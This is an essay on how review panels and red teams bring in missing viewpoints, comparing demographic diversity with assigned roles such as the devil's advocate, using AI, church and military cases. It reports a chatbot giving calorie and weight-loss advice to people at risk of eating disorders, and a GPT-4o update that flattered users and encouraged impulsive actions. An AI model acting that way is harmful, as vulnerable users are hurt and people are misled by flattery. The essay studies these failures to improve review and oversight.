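# Demographic diversity and assigned roles in red teams and review panels

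## Two ways to bring a missing viewpoint into a review

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system or plan to expose its failure modes, the distinct ways it can go wrong. A review panel is a group that examines a case, product or proposal and judges it or advises on it. Armies, courts, hospitals and software companies have long relied on such groups, and developers of artificial intelligence now do too. In all these fields, reviewers tend to notice what their own lives and training have prepared them to notice, and they miss problems that none of them has the background to recognize.

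Organisations have tried to bring missing viewpoints into reviews in two ways. They can vary who the reviewers are, usually by seeking demographic diversity, meaning variation in traits such as race, gender, age, nationality or class. Or they can give a reviewer a designated role, meaning a duty to supply a particular viewpoint, whoever the reviewer is. There is some reason to expect results from both, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists a red team's composition and instructions among the things that can significantly change what the team finds.

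### A chatbot that gave diet advice

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. At first it could give only prewritten answers, but Cass, the company that operated it, later added a feature that let it compose new ones. NEDA says nobody told it about the change, while Cass's founder says the contract covered it.

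According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder that began in childhood, tried Tessa in May 2023. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it suggested "healthy eating habits". A few questions later, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Maxwell said afterwards that this advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on losing weight makes the illness worse. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization her screenshots.

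If a panel of engineers and product managers had reviewed the new feature before its release, they would have read ordinary diet advice and probably approved it. A standard checklist might not have caught the problem either. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, point out that the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but explicitly excluded dieting advice. They interviewed 15 experts, including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the team behind the original Tessa. She told them that a chatbot's answer might agree with the general guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population".

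The organisers of such a review could have added someone like Maxwell, who saw the problem after only a few messages, to the panel. Or they could have kept the same panel and told one engineer to play a person with a history of eating disorders who asks Tessa for help with a diet. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions this assignment among the roles that AI red-teamers play. An engineer who took the role seriously would at least ask Tessa the right questions. Recognising the answers as harmful is harder, because the harmful advice looks sensible.

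Recruiting the people at risk can harm or burden them, a problem that assigning the role to an engineer avoids. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed clinicians, researchers and advocates, partly because they worried that discussing such chatbot conversations could harm people who have had the illness. Gillespie and colleagues also worry about asking marginalised communities to explain their marginalisation to a company, often without pay.

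### What demographic diversity stands in for

Maxwell recognised Tessa's advice because she had heard much the same at age ten, when she was on a Weight Watchers diet. A form listing her age, race and gender would not have revealed the knowledge she brought to the test. Reviewers can also differ in opinion. Two clinicians with the same training, for example, may disagree about whether a chatbot should ever discuss weight. Knowledge and opinion are hard to check before the work begins, but demographic traits are easy to record, so organisations recruit by demography as a proxy for both.

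Demographic diversity can fail completely as a proxy for diversity of viewpoint. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, in an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, gave the example of American presidents' cabinets, which include men and women of several races whom the president has picked for loyalty and ideological similarity. Conversely, a nurse, a lawyer and a former patient may share an age, race and gender and still know very different things about a hospital.

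Studies of offensive language give some idea of how well demographic traits stand in for viewpoint on average. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which several people had judged each item. No single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same item, and in two of the datasets the maximum was below 3%. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed only slightly more often than pairs from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, compared with overall agreement of 63 to 71%.

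The group differences can still be real. Wang and colleagues treat each judgement as the sum of a baseline for the item, a shift associated with the rater's demographic profile, and a residual specific to the rater. Averaging over *n* raters from the same group divides the variance of the residual by *n* and leaves the shift unchanged, so a group average can reveal a pattern that is undetectable in one person's judgements. This is a problem for review panels, which are small and often have room for only one recruit from a given group, because one recruit's judgements differ from the baseline mostly because of the residual.

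A demographic trait that predicts little about reviewers' judgments in general may still matter for particular items. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) fitted statistical models to four datasets of harmful language, allowing for some raters being harsher than others. In two datasets, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself. In a third, the most consistent predictors were attitudes to the particular comment, such as whether the rater thought it should be removed. That finding is weaker than it looks, since wanting a comment removed is close to rating it toxic. In the fourth, there were signs that women rate texts with prostitution-related slurs as more toxic than men do, and Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women of different backgrounds judge slurs aimed at women.

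Studies of whole teams suggest at most a weak link between diversity and performance. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The average correlation with performance was 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity (which here includes personality and education) and 0.042 for job-related diversity (mainly function and length of service). All three differ reliably from zero but are too small to matter much in practice, though individual results varied widely and the link was somewhat more positive for complex or creative tasks. Nearly half of the studies concerned management teams, and a company's results under its executives are a very different measure from the number of flaws a red team finds. For red teams, these averages therefore justify little more than caution about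 promising large benefits from diversity.

*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* uses simulations and surveys to identify three conditions that must hold for a small mixed crowd to estimate a number better than a homogeneous one. Social identity has to predict people's estimates, the effect has to be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates have to fall on opposite sides of the truth. These conditions rarely held across seven surveys. Searching for flaws is less demanding because nobody averages the answers, so it is enough for one reviewer to see what the others missed.

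There is also evidence that demographic mixing can help without adding information. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people in South East Asia and North America traded in an artificial property market. Every trader had all the facts needed to price the properties, and once trading began they could communicate only by buying and selling. Traders in ethnically mixed groups still priced more accurately and produced fewer bubbles. Something about being in a mixed group changed how they used the same facts, an effect that is missed if diversity is treated only as a stand-in for knowledge.

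### Four kinds of designated role

A designated role can take the form of an opponent, a specialist, an advocate or an assigned viewpoint.

An opponent argues against the conclusion the group favours. The best-known version is the devil's advocate, whom the group appoints to argue the other side regardless of personal belief. The title comes from the Catholic Church's procedure for naming saints. At Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, staff who have decided which share to buy spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who actually holds the dissenting view. She has a low opinion of devil's advocacy that lasts only ten minutes.

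A specialist reviewer covers one field. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) divides the testing of AI systems by specialty, assigning the model's vulnerabilities to technical teams, conflicts with regulation to policy experts, questions of value to ethicists and effects in real use to domain specialists. Fitzsimmons-Craft gave Winecoff and Klyman an example from her work on a rule-based chatbot, which asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they answered. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found that some users had named the visibility of their bones, and the team revised the design. A programmer looking for bugs would have found none, because the chatbot was working as designed.

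An advocate speaks for the interests of a group and may or may not belong to it. A patient representative on a hospital committee is the usual example. Monika Ostroff, who directs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, acted as an advocate for Tessa's users without being appointed. In October 2022 she complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. A specialist such as a dietician might reasonably call that advice correct, but an advocate's loyalty is to the group, so she has to ask how the advice will affect the people who read it.

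A reviewer with an assigned viewpoint examines the product as somebody else would, such as a beginner, a saboteur or the dieting user described above. This reviewer need not know more than the others or disagree with them. If the instruction works, it does so by changing where they look. Gillespie and colleagues describe hostile roles, such as a harasser or a terrorist, as well as innocent ones. Assigning a category of harm is slightly different, because it specifies what testers should look for but not whose viewpoint they should take. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises partly by whether testers had an open-ended target or specific categories of harm to look for.

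### Combining the two

Recruitment and assignment are separate decisions, so an organisation can make either, both or neither. For a chatbot with three reviewers the possibilities look like this:

| | No designated role | One designated role |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar reviewers** | Three engineers test the chatbot as they see fit | Three engineers, one of whom tests it as a user with a history of eating disorders |
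| **Varied reviewers** | Two engineers and a person who has had an eating disorder, all testing as they see fit | The same mixed group, in which that person has the duty to look for harms to such users |

Suppose a product has ten flaws. Six are common flaws, which any reviewer catches with probability 0.5. The other four are niche flaws, which concern one group of users. An outsider, meaning a reviewer who does not belong to that group, catches each niche flaw with probability 0.05. An insider, meaning a reviewer who belongs to the group and has the relevant knowledge, catches each with probability 0.5.

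The measure of success is coverage, the share of existing failure modes that at least one reviewer finds. A panel misses a flaw only if every member misses it. If the three members catch it with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and do so independently, then

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Three outsiders have a 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 chance of finding each common flaw, so on average they find 5.25 of the six. Their chance of finding each niche flaw is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, so on average they find 0.57 of the four. In total, they find an average of 5.8 of the ten flaws, or 58%. Replacing one outsider with an insider raises the chance of finding each niche flaw to 1 − 0.95² × 0.5, or about 0.55, and the average total to 7.4.

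A panel can instead keep its three outsiders and assign one of them to look for niche flaws. We assume this raises that reviewer's chance of catching a niche flaw from 0.05 to 0.25 but lowers the chance of catching a common one from 0.5 to 0.3, because the reviewer has less attention for common flaws. An insider with the same assignment catches niche flaws with probability 0.7 and common ones with probability 0.3.

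| Panel | Common flaws found (of 6) | Niche flaws found (of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outsiders | 5.25 | 0.57 | 5.8 |
| Three outsiders, one with the duty | 4.95 | 1.29 | 6.2 |
| Two outsiders and an insider | 5.25 | 2.19 | 7.4 |
| Two outsiders and an insider with the duty | 4.95 | 2.92 | 7.9 |

With these numbers, including an insider helps far more than assigning an outsider to look for niche flaws. To match the unassigned insider, the assigned outsider would have to catch niche flaws with probability *q*, where 4.95 + 4 × [1 − 0.95² × (1 − *q*)] = 7.445, so *q* is about 0.58. This is higher than the insider's own 0.5 because the assigned outsider catches fewer common flaws and has to make up the difference. Adding more outsiders is also a poor substitute, since it takes nine of them, with no assigned duties, to match two outsiders and an insider.

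The ranking depends on the example's assumptions, including the share of niche flaws and whether the recruit really is an insider. Giving an outsider the duty raises the panel's chance of finding each niche flaw by 0.18 and lowers its chance of finding each common flaw by 0.05, so the duty helps overall only if at least three of the ten flaws are niche. An organisation that recruits by a demographic trait may also get someone who knows no more about the niche flaws than the outsiders do. If the recruit has the insider's knowledge with probability *s*, the panel with the recruit and no assigned duty finds 5.82 + 1.62*s* flaws on average, which is more than the panel with an assigned outsider finds once *s* passes about 0.26. Recruiting by a fairly weak proxy for insider knowledge can therefore still work better than assigning the duty, provided that insiders are as effective and instructions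 as ineffective as the example assumes.

The table also assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and in the extreme case, where all three outsiders miss the same common flaws, they find three of the six instead of 5.25. Three experiments in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* suggest that instructions can reduce this overlap. The researchers steered some judges towards intuition and others towards analysis. In the two experiments that compared errors directly, errors were less correlated between the two groups than within each group. Combining both groups gave better crowd judgements than using either alone, even in the third experiment, where the intuitive judges were individually less accurate. The experiments tested pooled judgements, not searches for flaws, but they suggest a possible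 advantage of assigned roles that the table leaves out.

### Finding, recognising and acting

The formula counts a flaw as caught once a single reviewer notices it. But this does not help the product's users until someone recognises the failure as serious and the group acts on it.

Reviewers can notice a problem without identifying it or changing the decision, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its review, reports that automated tests had looked good and that the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who talk at length with each new model had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But some were more concerned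 about a change in tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the favourable results and launched the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

A tester who had lived through a mental health crisis might have named the behaviour sooner. An appointed opponent with the authority to delay a launch might have changed the decision without finding anything new, by arguing that the experts' unease deserved more weight than the figures.

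Reviewers of the Tessa chatbot found individual bad answers, and the company acted on each but failed to recognize the wider problem. Ostroff reported diet advice seven months before Maxwell did, and the text was quickly removed. Another unsuitable answer came to light in early 2023, and Cass says it dealt with that one right away too. The chatbot still stayed online until Maxwell's screenshots became public.

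Studies of reviewers usually measure one of three outcomes: finding a problem, recognizing how serious it is, or acting on it. They measure finding by counting reported defects, recognition by severity ratings, and action by changed verdicts or cancelled launches. Success on one outcome does not ensure success on the next. For AI red teams, the least is known about action. Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems these teams identify ever get fixed.

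## The Catholic devil's advocate and its military successors

The original devil's advocate was the Promoter of the Faith, an official of the Catholic Church. When Catholics ask the Church to canonise a dead person (declare them a saint), officials in Rome examine the person's life and any miracles that believers attribute to the person's prayers. For about 350 years, the promoter had to raise objections. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit with the same nickname after the 1973 war. The unit could write papers and speak at meetings, but it lacked the promoter's power to hold up a case until somebody answered him.

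### How the promoter worked

Writers disagree about when the office began. CounterPunch (2016) credits Pope Sixtus V with creating it in 1587. Gray's (2015) doctoral thesis in canon law, *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, describes a slower development. Sixtus created the Congregation of Rites, which handled canonisations, in January 1588, but his decree mentions no promoter. Over the next decades the Congregation borrowed a church prosecutor, case by case, to argue against candidates. Medieval church courts had introduced such prosecutors so that a judge would not also have to act as the accuser. In 1630 Pope Urban VIII made written objections compulsory, and in January 1631 he appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent promoter. Fanning (2019), in *Promotor Fidei*, dates the office to 1708, when Clement XI began to separate it from the prosecutor's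 job.

The promoter answered to the pope, who appointed him and decided every case after hearing the cardinals' opinions. He also helped gather the evidence. Under the Church's 1917 code of law, the candidate's supporters were represented by a postulator, who proposed witnesses. The promoter or his local counterpart could call other witnesses and attend the hearings. He also wrote the questions, which stayed under seal until the hearing.

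His objections covered both the candidate and the procedure. According to Fanning, they included natural explanations for supposed miracles and selfish motives for supposedly heroic deeds. Gray adds that if supporters claimed the candidate had died a martyr, the promoter could question the killer's motives. He could also object to signs of premature worship, such as lamps at the tomb or a picture of the candidate with a halo. Urban VIII had banned these because they could manufacture the popular reputation for holiness that a case depended on.

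A lawyer for the candidate's side then had to reply in writing. The objections and replies went into a file with the evidence, and officials discussed the file at three meetings, the last before the pope. The promoter could file new objections each time. According to Fanning, the case could not move forward until the promoter's objections had satisfactory answers. The promoter could delay a case but not veto it, because others judged the answers.

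The promoter did not have to oppose every candidate. When the case of Charles Borromeo, a former archbishop of Milan, came up in 1610, the prosecutor acting as promoter stated he had nothing to say against it. Gray also quotes Noval, a commentator on the 1917 code, who thought a promoter could concede facts that were plainly true but should raise even slight difficulties, because these often turn out to be serious. The promoter had to look for objections but could report that he had found none, so the modern devil's advocate, who argues against the group's favoured conclusion whatever the evidence, is a cruder version of the original.

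It is hard to say how many unworthy candidates the promoter stopped. In *Devil's Advocate*, Molinari writes that supporters had to abandon several promising cases because they could not answer the promoter's objections. He mentions statistics but gives no figures. He also thinks the objections improved the successful cases by forcing supporters to research the candidate more thoroughly. If so, a count of blocked candidates would understate the promoter's effect, since supporters who expected hard questions could repair or drop a weak case before the promoter saw it.

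### What the 1983 reform changed

In the constitution *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, Pope John Paul II (1983) kept the office of promoter but changed its work, although popular accounts say that he abolished it. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess the case, votes in the meeting and reports on it. He also attends the cardinals' meeting as a non-voting expert. A new official, the relator, prepares the file with a collaborator from outside the department. The constitution does not provide for the earlier exchange in which the promoter filed objections and the candidate's lawyer answered them.

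The promoter in 2024, Alberto Royo Mejía, nevertheless considered himself the successor to the devil's advocate. In Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day 'devil's advocate' in the process of canonization* (2024), he said that the title had changed but "the idea is the same". Gray reads the law as no longer explicitly requiring the promoter to oppose the case. Both may be right, because a promoter can still look for problems without a legal duty to do so. But he now receives a file that others have completed, and the candidate's side has no formal duty to answer him.

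Vatican experts had argued about this change before it happened. Fabijan Veraja, an official in the department's historical section, thought the objections and replies were often an academic exercise that taught nobody anything about the candidate. He wanted trained historians to study the documents and resolve the difficulties before the file went to the theologians. Michele D'Alfonso, a lawyer who represented candidates, replied that a contest between two opposed sides was the only suitable way to become certain enough to canonise someone. He also trusted witnesses more than documents, because a witness can be put under oath and cross-examined. In 1981 the Polish bishops also pointed out that one promoter could hardly evaluate every case at every stage, and suggested having several, each with a specialty.

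The reform mostly followed Veraja. It reduced the role of the opponent and gave more of the work to specialists, so the years after 1983 do not show what happens when a panel loses its opponent and nothing takes its place. The new arrangement still has a weakness, because the relator is responsible for both preparing the file and reporting its problems, and people tend to be poor critics of their own work. The rules partly address this by making the outside collaborator swear not to hide gaps or difficulties.

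### Did the reform cause the rise in canonisations?

Canonisations rose steeply after 1983, and CounterPunch presents this "tremendous increase" as the unsurprising result of removing the devil's advocate. The totals in the table come from Catholic World Report's *The New Saints and Blesseds of 2013* (2013) and, for Pope Francis, from Cummings's *Pope Francis canonized 942 saints during his papacy* (2025). The annual rates are approximate.

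| Period | People canonised | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18th century | 29 | 0.3 |
| 1800–1903 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 1903–1978 | 168 | 2.2 |
| John Paul II, 1978–2005 | 482 | 18 |
| Benedict XVI, 2005–2013 | 45 | 6 |
| Francis, 2013–2025 | 942 | 79 |

These figures divide at 1978, when John Paul II became pope, rather than at the 1983 reform. The rate was already rising long before the reform. It nearly tripled from the first period to the second and nearly tripled again in the third, while the promoter still had his powers.

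Much of the later jump comes from large groups of martyrs, because a pope can canonise hundreds of people in one decision. Of John Paul II's 482 saints, 402 were martyrs. The other 80 amount to about three a year, not far above the 2.2 a year of 1903–1978, although that earlier figure includes martyrs. Without the 813 martyrs of Otranto, in Italy, Francis's rate falls from 79 a year to about 11. The differences between popes are also smaller if we count ceremonies instead of saints. Commonweal gives 51 canonisation ceremonies for John Paul II and ten for Benedict, or about 1.9 and 1.3 a year.

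Several other things changed as well:

- **Miracles.** The Los Angeles Times' *A saint in the family* reports that John Paul II cut the number of miracles needed from four to two. His 1983 constitution explains how officials should examine miracles but sets no number, so the cut must have come through another rule or a change in practice. Francis went further and, as the Washington Examiner's *Martyrs, miracles and the stuff of making saints* notes, declared one Brazilian saint without the necessary miracle.
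- **Capacity.** Royo Mejía said that cases used to get stuck because the promoter alone had to study them all, and that the relators greatly sped things up. The Vatican could therefore have approved more saints even if the relators were just as strict as he had been.
- **Local inquiries.** The constitution gave bishops the right to open an inquiry themselves. Under rules from 1969, they had needed Rome's permission first.
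- **Papal policy.** John Paul II wanted modern, local saints whose lives would inspire ordinary Catholics, according to the Los Angeles Times. Barro and McCleary (2017) quote a description of his preference for candidates from outside Europe and the Middle East, where most saints had come from.

Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, also found that a region's rate of canonisation depends strongly on how many of its people have been beatified, the previous stage, and are awaiting canonisation. John Paul II beatified more than 1,300 people, which gave his successors many candidates. Barro and McCleary found that he and Benedict beatified people at a much higher rate than earlier popes. Their result cannot separate the effect of the two popes from that of the rules, because nearly all of both papacies fell after the reform.

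Benedict's papacy is the best available evidence that a pope's own policy matters, since he worked under the 1983 constitution but canonised people at about a third of John Paul II's rate. The Independent's *Vatican halts John Paul II's 'saint factory'* quotes a senior official who said that Benedict read every file page by page and held back cases until he was satisfied with the miracles. A demanding pope could therefore do some of the promoter's old work. Still, Benedict canonised more than twice as many people a year as the popes of 1903–1978. The reform, the larger stock of candidates and the lower number of miracles required may each explain part of that gap.

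### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In 1973 Egyptian forces surprised Israel on the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, after Israeli intelligence had misread Egypt's intentions. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a unit to challenge the prevailing view. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* reports that military intelligence created the unit, called the Department of Control, in 1974 to check and contradict other intelligence branches' assessments. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turned out to be true. The department had shrunk to a handful of staff by the time The Cipher Brief published *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

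The unit was small, but it could reach the country's leaders. In September 2023, the month before Hamas attacked on 7 October, the prevailing assessment was that the group, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet and had been deterred from attacking. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, describes four attempts by the unit's head to challenge this view. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September that went to decision-makers across the army and the government. He also made the case in person at an annual strategy meeting on 26 September and at a weekly discussion on 27 September that the military intelligence chief attended.

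The unit's head had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its strategic position was changing, as its rival, the Palestinian Authority, showed signs of recovery and Israel moved towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. In the passages that The Times of Israel quotes, he named no date, place or method of attack. A general could have accepted the whole argument and still not have known to reinforce the Gaza border that week. The account also comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress how clearly he had warned. His claim about who received the papers is easier to trust than his summary of them, because the recipients could have contradicted it.

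People outside the unit had more specific evidence but fared no better. Lawfare describes a non-commissioned officer who sent her superiors three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises simulating raids on civilians and military targets. Women who watched the border also reported suspicious activity, including attempts to disable security cameras. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, quotes an email in which a sergeant known as "V" told senior intelligence officers that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

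Because these people were authentic dissenters, their failure suggests that the unit's status as an appointed critic was not the only reason for its lack of influence. The Cipher Brief attributes the failure to senior officials' unquestioning belief that Hamas was cautious and their refusal to see contrary signs as warnings.

The army's investigation, published in February 2025, points the same way. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers noticed signs of Hamas activity that night and explained them away, partly by attributing them to Hamas's general concerns. The investigators named nobody as personally responsible, and there was still no state commission of inquiry. Later in 2025, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*, the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed independent experts to examine why the military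 had failed to act. These reports give a good deal of detail about how officers handled raw intelligence, but much less about what the unit's readers thought of its papers.

### The right to object and the right to be answered

The Israeli unit could put its disagreement in front of the people in charge, but a minister who received one of the September papers could find it interesting and still do nothing. When the old promoter objected, the candidate's side had to reply before the case could proceed. The promoter gave the cardinals both his objections and the lawyer's reply to compare.

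A right to be answered is especially valuable to an appointed opponent, because readers can learn little from the mere fact that such a person objects. Suppose an intelligence assessment is wrong in 5% of months. A unit with a duty to challenge it writes a critical paper every month when the assessment is wrong, and in 90% of months when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the assessment is wrong, given that a paper has arrived, is

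0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.055

The paper's arrival raises the chance from 5% to only 5.5%. An analyst with no such duty might protest in half of the months when the assessment is wrong and in 5% of the months when it is right. That analyst's protest would raise the chance to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a busy reader may ignore a unit that always disagrees. The reader has to study the unit's arguments to learn more, and a duty to reply forces somebody to do that. How far this applies to the September papers depends on how often the unit had given similar warnings before, and The Times of Israel gives no figure.

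The Church's rule would be difficult to copy in an intelligence service. Officials can postpone a canonisation until objections are answered, but an assessment such as "Hamas is deterred" stays in force until someone changes it, so an unanswered objection delays nothing. The army could create a similar decision point by requiring the head of research to answer each paper in writing, and state what evidence would change the assessment, before renewing it. This would take time that analysts may not have in a crisis. The answers could also become a routine, which was Veraja's complaint about the exchanges in Rome.

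### Evidence without a control group

Neither history includes a comparison group, such as a church similar to the Vatican that kept the old procedure or an army similar to Israel's that had no devil's advocate, so both provide limited evidence about how many failures such a critic finds.

The Israeli unit's warnings are famous because an attack followed. Judging its accuracy would also require knowing about its false alarms and the mistakes it quietly corrected, which get little press coverage. The facts of this case also took time to settle. In 2024, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, noted that systematic analyses were rare and that early claims that Israel had received no warnings had proved wrong. Still, if the officer's account is correct, this case shows that giving a designated opponent access to a country's leaders does not guarantee that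 they will reconsider.

The available canonisation figures count only approvals, so they don't show how many were mistakes. Even if the reform caused the whole rise, the extra saints might be unworthy people whom the old promoter would have stopped, or worthy people whom he would only have delayed. Measuring coverage requires an independent record of the flaws, and nobody has a list of people who were wrongly canonised. The Vatican's archives could support a better test. Organisers could give historians a sample of files from before 1983 with the promoter's objections removed, then count how many of the objections that had proved serious the historians raised on their own.

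## Experiments comparing assigned and sincere dissent

Laboratory experiments can supply the comparison groups that the histories of the Vatican and Israeli intelligence lack. Researchers can give some groups an appointed advocate, others a sincere dissenter and others no dissenter, while keeping the task the same. Experiments on appointed critics date from the 1970s, and their results appear to conflict. Management researchers mostly found that a devil's advocate improves a group's plans, while Nemeth found that an advocate does little to improve listeners' thinking and may entrench their views. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared the advocate with different alternatives.

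### Nemeth's two experiments

Nemeth began the first experiment in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley, and published it in 2001 along with a follow-up. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In the first, participants sat in groups of four around a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". The researchers picked a case in which people favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

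The participants believed they were reading each other's arguments, but the researchers had written them all in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition, the remaining member, person B, agreed as well, so there was no dissent. In another, B sincerely favoured high compensation. In a third, B argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both conditions with dissent.

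Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was original or a paraphrase, and whether the thoughts favoured the participant's position or considered both sides. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced the most original thoughts and considered both sides evenly. People who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial position.

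In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) describe cognitive bolstering, in which listeners respond to a challenge by strengthening their original view. Suppose an appointed critic tells an engineer that a chatbot's diet advice could hurt some users. The engineer may reply that the advice matches official guidelines, that most users will benefit and that the chatbot tells people to see a doctor. Each reply gives the engineer another reason to approve the product. A sincere critic might provoke the same replies, but the engineer would also have to wonder why a colleague who has seen the same chatbot disagrees.

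Nemeth concludes that using a devil's advocate seems to do the opposite of what its users intend. She found that an advocate leaves people more one-sided than a sincere dissenter does. But her account of the bolstering does not include a comparison with the groups that heard no dissent, which is needed to show that an advocate also leaves people more one-sided than silence would.

The second experiment tested whether a better version of the advocate would work. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer. The dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same prewritten comments in every condition. Only the group's information about her differed:

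| Condition | Had the experimenter asked her to play the role? | What the group knew about her real opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissent | No | She believed her argument |
| Advocate, opinion unknown | Yes | Nothing |
| Advocate, opinion opposed to the role | Yes | She agreed with the majority |
| Advocate, opinion consistent with the role | Yes | She believed her argument |

The participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality. Authentic dissent beat all three versions of the advocate. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so it made no detectable difference whether the group knew the advocate's opinion or whether she shared the view she was defending. Failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, especially in a small experiment. Still, the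 gap between the authentic dissenter and the consistent advocate is striking because they differed only in whether somebody had asked them to take the role. Both believed what they argued, the group knew it, and they used the same words.

Nemeth attributes that gap to how people treat someone who is acting. They know the advocate is playing a part and they cannot persuade her out of it, so they engage with her differently. Nemeth also thinks that a role-player does not display the courage of somebody who volunteers an unpopular view. The earlier point that a routine objector's protests carry little information cannot explain the gap. When the group knows that an advocate believes her case, it learns that someone considered the same problem and reached a different conclusion, so a perfectly rational listener would take her as seriously as the authentic dissenter.

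Because the researchers scripted the authentic dissenter too, both experiments measure the effect of listeners' belief that a dissenter is sincere. Outside the laboratory, sincere dissenters may have other advantages, such as knowing more about the problem or arguing for longer. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people appointed as devil's advocates struggled to argue points they did not believe and gave superficial counterarguments. Nemeth's advocates avoided this problem because they had a script, but the script also gave the sincere dissenter a competent case, which a lone objector in a real meeting may not be able to make.

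Both experiments also measured only the effect on listeners, not on the person playing the advocate. If Finchwood Capital's memos against its own decisions change anyone's mind, it could well be the writer's.

### Advocates against unchallenged plans

Management researchers usually gave groups a business case and asked for a strategic plan. Some groups used devil's advocacy, in which one side criticises the plan. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics must also propose a rival plan based on different assumptions. The comparison groups either worked by consensus, discussing the case until they agreed, or used an "expert" approach, in which an expert gives the planner a recommendation that nobody criticises.

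Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than the expert approach. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised the research as showing that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group performance over expert approaches without conflict. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the two methods with consensus among fast-rising middle managers who made repeated decisions. Groups using either method made better decisions than the consensus groups.

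It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is the better method. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task without a well-defined answer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan than those using dialectical inquiry. For a review panel, the quality of assumptions may matter more than speed, since false assumptions often cause plans to fail.

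These experiments differ from Nemeth's in the critics' power as well as in the comparison group. In a common version of the management procedure, half of the group drafts a plan, the other half criticises it, and the drafters revise it until both halves accept the result. The critics therefore have something close to the Vatican promoter's old right to be answered, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the advocate's comments, disagree and move on. Cognitive bolstering may do less damage when listeners have to change the plan as well as think about it, although no experiment described here tested the effect of the right to be answered separately.

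### Real disagreement and an appointed advocate together

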